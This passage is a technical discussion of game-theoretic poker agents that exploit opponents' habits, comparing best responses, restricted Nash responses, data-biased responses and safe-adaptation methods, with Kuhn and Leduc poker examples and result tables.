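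Anchors also copy human errors and may make them more damaging. The human Hanabi games used for training averaged 15.9 points, but two imitation agents averaged only 8.8 when they drew moves from their predicted probabilities. Some of their bad moves came from the training games, and others were unlikely moves that the agents occasionally drew. One such move can lose the team all its points. Always choosing the most likely move raised the average to 19.7, but an agent that does this no longer reproduces human frequencies. Anchored search at λ = 10 averaged 15.2, close to the human score, because it removed many of the worst mistakes while still randomizing its moves.

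An agent can also match an overall human frequency while differing from people in each situation. Suppose people bluff 60 per cent of the time in small pots and 20 per cent in large ones, and both are equally common. An anchor without pot size as an input will learn to bluff 40 per cent of the time in both. This matches the overall human rate, but gives a log loss of 0.673, compared with 0.587 for a model that separates the two. Pulling an agent more strongly toward this anchor makes it copy the error more closely, and an opponent could profit by calling its bluffs in large pots more often than they would call a person's.

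## Training against a fitted model of human opponents

Developers can also train an agent against a model fitted to records of human play. If the model stays fixed, reinforcement learning approaches a best response to it. A best response usually wins more than an equilibrium strategy does against people who play as the model predicts, but it is usually exploitable itself.

### One habit in Kuhn poker

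Suppose the second player calls a bet with the Queen at rate *c* and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. With the Jack, the first player earns −0.5 − 1.5*c* chips on average by bluffing and −1 by checking, so the two choices are equally good when *c* is 1/3. If the fitted rate is 0.2, always bluffing should earn 0.2 chips more per Jack than checking, but if the true rate is 0.5, it earns 0.25 chips less.

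The model also changes how to play the King. At *c* = 0.2, betting the King earns 1.1 chips, while checking and letting the opponent bluff earns 7/6. The best response therefore bets every Jack and checks every King. The table gives the first player's average result in chips per hand, assuming the best response breaks ties in the safest way.

| First player's strategy | Queen calls 20% | Queen calls 33.3% | Queen calls 50% | Queen always calls |
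|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium strategy | −0.056 | −0.056 | −0.056 | −0.056 |
| Best response to the 20% model | +0.011 | −0.056 | −0.139 | −0.389 |

The equilibrium strategies gain nothing from an opponent who folds too many Queens, because the extra chips they win by bluffing are exactly offset by the chips they miss when their Kings are called less often. The best response to this opponent wins slightly from a seat that otherwise loses, but it loses 0.389 chips per hand to an opponent who calls every bet.

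### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise. They add a hidden chance move at the start of each hand that forces the opponent to follow the model with probability *p*. Otherwise the opponent is free to play to win. The learner's equilibrium strategy in this changed game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* = 0 and a best response to the model when *p* = 1.

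In the Kuhn example, the free opponent can call more often to offset the model's low calling rate. But even if it calls with every Queen, the overall rate is only 0.2*p* + (1 − *p*), which falls below 1/3 when *p* exceeds 5/6. The learner keeps to an equilibrium strategy when *p* is below 5/6 and bluffs with every Jack when *p* is above it. Compared with equilibrium, bluffing with every Jack gains 1/15 of a chip per hand if the model is right and loses 1/3 of a chip in the worst case. Because the possible loss is five times the gain, the learner needs to be at least five-sixths sure that the model is right.

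Kuhn poker has only this one jump, but an opponent in a larger game may have many flaws, and exploiting some of them exposes the response to much smaller losses than exploiting others. As *p* rises, the response first exploits the flaws that yield the most gain for the exploitability they add, so gain climbs steeply at low exploitability and then levels off. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same exploitability or less can win more from the model.

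They tested the method in two-player limit hold'em against seven programs and an approximate equilibrium strategy. For each program, they computed a best response and a restricted response. They chose *p* so that the restricted response was exploitable for about 10 big blinds per hundred hands in a simplified version of the game. The table shows winnings in big blinds per hundred hands for three of the targets. The averages cover all eight opponents, including the target.

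| Target | Best response against target | Best response, average | Restricted response against target | Restricted response, average | Equilibrium against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 13.7 | −12.9 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| A80 | 104.8 | −14.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| S1399 | 11.8 | −1.1 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

The best responses won the most from their targets but did badly against other programs. The restricted responses kept much of the gain against PsOpti4 and nearly all of it against S1399, but less than a third against the very weak A80. Their averages were close to the approximate equilibrium strategy's 5.6, so a wrong model lowered their results only slightly.

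These results depended on a lot of data. Johanson and colleagues typically built each model from 5 million hands that the target played against a simple program, which called and raised at random. Few people have played that many recorded hands, and nobody has played them against such a program.

### Trusting the model only where there is data

With fewer hands, a restricted response can be worse than using no model. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that with under 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made the response more exploitable. The response also overfitted, winning more against the model but less against the real opponent. Games in which the opponent played itself were of no use because they left too many situations unobserved, and in those situations the model defaulted to predicting that the opponent would call.

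Their data-biased response replaces the single *p* with a separate probability for each information set. This probability depends on *n*, the number of times the opponent has acted there, and on a maximum, *P*. If *n* is zero, the opponent is completely free at that information set, so the learner prepares for the worst. Johanson and Bowling tried four rules:

- *P* after a single observation
- *P* after ten observations, and zero before that
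- a steady rise from zero to *P* over the first ten observations
- *P* × *n*/(1 + *n*), which approaches *P* gradually

The single-observation rule still overfitted, but the other three rules did not, even with *P* = 1. The steady-rise rule also gave useful results with self-play data and with anywhere from 100 to a million games, although the gain from 100 or 1,000 games was very small.

These rules can still give too much weight to a small sample. Suppose a Kuhn poker opponent has faced ten bets with the Queen and called two of them. Under the fourth rule with *P* = 1, the probability of following the model is 10/11, which is above the 5/6 threshold, so the learner bluffs with every Jack. But an opponent who calls with probability 1/3 will call two or fewer of ten bets about 30 per cent of the time.

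Another remedy is to start the opponent model from a better guess. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, combine the opponent's observed frequencies with an equilibrium strategy, then play a best response to the result. The model therefore stays close to equilibrium play where data is scarce, but the best response can still be very exploitable. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows that existing methods are not guaranteed to converge to the opponent's true strategy, even with unlimited play.

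Johanson and Bowling also assumed that the observer sees both players' cards after every hand. Most records of human play don't show folded cards, so modeling human bluffing requires inferring many of the cards that were visible in these experiments.

### Safe exploitation

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. Over a long match, a player can do this by risking only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes that lose chips even against an equilibrium strategy, such as folding Kings. If the opponent's only mistake is calling too rarely with Queens, the equilibrium strategies gain nothing from it, so a perfectly safe player could never start exploiting it.

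Many methods therefore accept a small, fixed risk. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that checks each new strategy before playing it. The agent counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations, and treats a frequency as a flaw only when its whole confidence interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium rate. It then computes restricted responses for several values of *p*, calculates exactly how much a worst-case opponent could win against each, and rejects any that exceed a limit. A bad model can therefore reduce the agent's profit, but it cannot raise the risk above that limit.

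In Leduc poker, with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand, the agent averaged 0.209 chips more than equilibrium against 24 scripted opponents. Best responses to the opponents' exact strategies would have gained 1.169. Using a coin flip before each hand to choose between equilibrium and a best response to the same model gained slightly more, 0.227, but was exploitable for up to 2.04 chips. The exact check needs a game small enough to search completely, so it wouldn't work in full hold'em.

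Small, widespread flaws were hard to confirm. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent chooses an action 28 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. Even with the margin reduced to 5 percentage points, the agent had begun to exploit one of the 12 opponents with widespread flaws after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. The test requires many observations partly because it monitors 30 frequencies throughout the match.

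### AlphaExploitem

AlphaExploitem, which Murgoci and colleagues introduced in May 2026, learns to adapt to an opponent without an explicit model of that opponent. One part of its neural network summarises each earlier hand against the current opponent, and another combines the summaries. Separate parts process the cards and betting in the current hand.

In Leduc poker, Murgoci and colleagues trained the agent with PPO against three groups of opponents: a league of five highly rated earlier versions, 25 other past versions, and eight scripted styles, including a "maniac" that raises 95 per cent of the time, a "calling station" that always calls, and a "nit" that plays only good hands. They then tested the agent against these styles and new ones. The table shows average winnings in chips per hand. The last column is the average of the published best-response results for the individual styles.

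| Opponents | Equilibrium strategy | AlphaExploitem, history hidden | AlphaExploitem, full history | Best response to each style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, training styles | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new styles | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, training styles | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new styles | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In Leduc poker, access to earlier hands roughly doubled the agent's winnings against both familiar and new playing styles. In Kuhn poker, it won over 90 per cent of the maximum against the styles it had trained on but only about half against new ones, so some of its skill there may be specific to the training scripts.

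The evidence that AlphaExploitem adapts safely is weaker. In Leduc poker the agent came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy, but a very exploitable player can do that too. In the Kuhn example, the player who bets every Jack and no Kings does exactly as well against an equilibrium opponent as an equilibrium strategy would, yet loses heavily to someone who always calls. Murgoci and colleagues did not measure AlphaExploitem's exploitability. Nearly all the test opponents kept to one style, so the results provide little evidence of how the agent would do against an opponent who sets a trap by changing style.

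### SafeAdapt-Poker

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) addresses changes in an opponent's style. Its agent starts from a frozen equilibrium strategy and has a fixed KL-divergence budget for deviating from it over the whole session. At each decision, a network uses the public history to propose deviations of different sizes. One model estimates the risk that a deviation will lose too much, and another estimates how useful the budget it consumes would have been later. The agent returns to the equilibrium strategy when the budget runs out or when the opponent's recent actions differ sharply from earlier ones.

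The table compares methods in Leduc poker. Gains and losses are relative to the frozen equilibrium strategy, presumably in chips per hand. OX-Search, from *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024), recomputes its strategy during play, while *StratFormer* (2026) uses a transformer to model the opponent.

| Method | Gain against weak opponents | Result against worst opponent | Exploitability |
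|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen equilibrium strategy | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Best response to the model | 0.110 | −0.185 | 0.156 |
| Restricted Nash response | 0.041 | −0.042 | 0.058 |
| Data-biased response | 0.049 | −0.054 | 0.064 |
| OX-Search | 0.059 | −0.030 | 0.041 |
| StratFormer | 0.066 | −0.045 | 0.052 |
| SafeAdapt-Poker | 0.072 | −0.013 | 0.026 |

SafeAdapt-Poker kept about 65 per cent of the best response's gain, and its worst loss was 7 per cent of the best response's worst loss. When an opponent lured the agent into adapting and then switched style, the agent recovered in about 12 hands, compared with 22 or 23 for OX-Search. The exploitability figures were calculated with the agent's memory and remaining budget frozen, so they don't measure how much an opponent could win by manipulating the agent over a whole session.

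The KL budget gives only a loose guarantee for whole sessions. If the budget is *B* and every result lies between −*U* and *U*, adapting changes the average result by at most *U*√(2*B*). A player can lose up to 13 chips per hand in standard Leduc poker, so a budget of 0.02 guarantees only that adapting lowers the average result by no more than 2.6 chips per hand. The measured losses were far smaller and are better evidence of safety.

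In a simplified version of no-limit hold'em, the agent scored 4.3 big blinds per hundred hands more than its unadapted equilibrium strategy did against 12 other programs. Local best response, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability, won 3.4 big blinds per hundred hands from the agent and 4.3 from the equilibrium strategy.

### From scripted styles to people

No matches against people have been reported for AlphaExploitem or SafeAdapt-Poker. Hu and colleagues used human hand records only to predict actions. For players absent from the fitting data, the agent's history model predicted 52.1 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 45.0 per cent for a model based on simple counts, and its log loss fell from 0.974 to 0.935. A player's earlier hands therefore help to predict their next action, but the test doesn't show how much an agent could win with those predictions.

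The gain from exploiting people may be much less than the scripted tests suggest, because human errors tend to be smaller. In the blind-stealing experiment, the small blinds bet about 66 per cent of their kings, compared with 50 per cent at equilibrium. The best response is to call with every king, which gains about 0.04 chips per hand over equilibrium. If a small blind noticed and bet only the ace, the caller would lose 0.125 chips per hand. A restricted Nash response would start calling with every king only once *p* passed about 0.76.

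People may be slow to exploit such a change. In *Hide and Seek*, poker players who faced a computer with a fixed flaw barely profited from it. A developer who expects similar opponents could reasonably accept more risk than the worst case would justify. That would be unwise against professionals who study an agent's games, or anyone with a program that can search for the agent's weaknesses.

A single model of the average person would also miss many individual errors. In the blind-stealing experiment, the poker players' calling errors largely cancelled out across players, so a best response to their average would gain almost nothing from their calling. To exploit individual players, an agent would have to learn each one's habits during play. But each player made only about 60 calling decisions with a king in 200 hands, far fewer than the roughly 1,000 observations needed to confirm an 18-point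 gap with Li and Huang's test.
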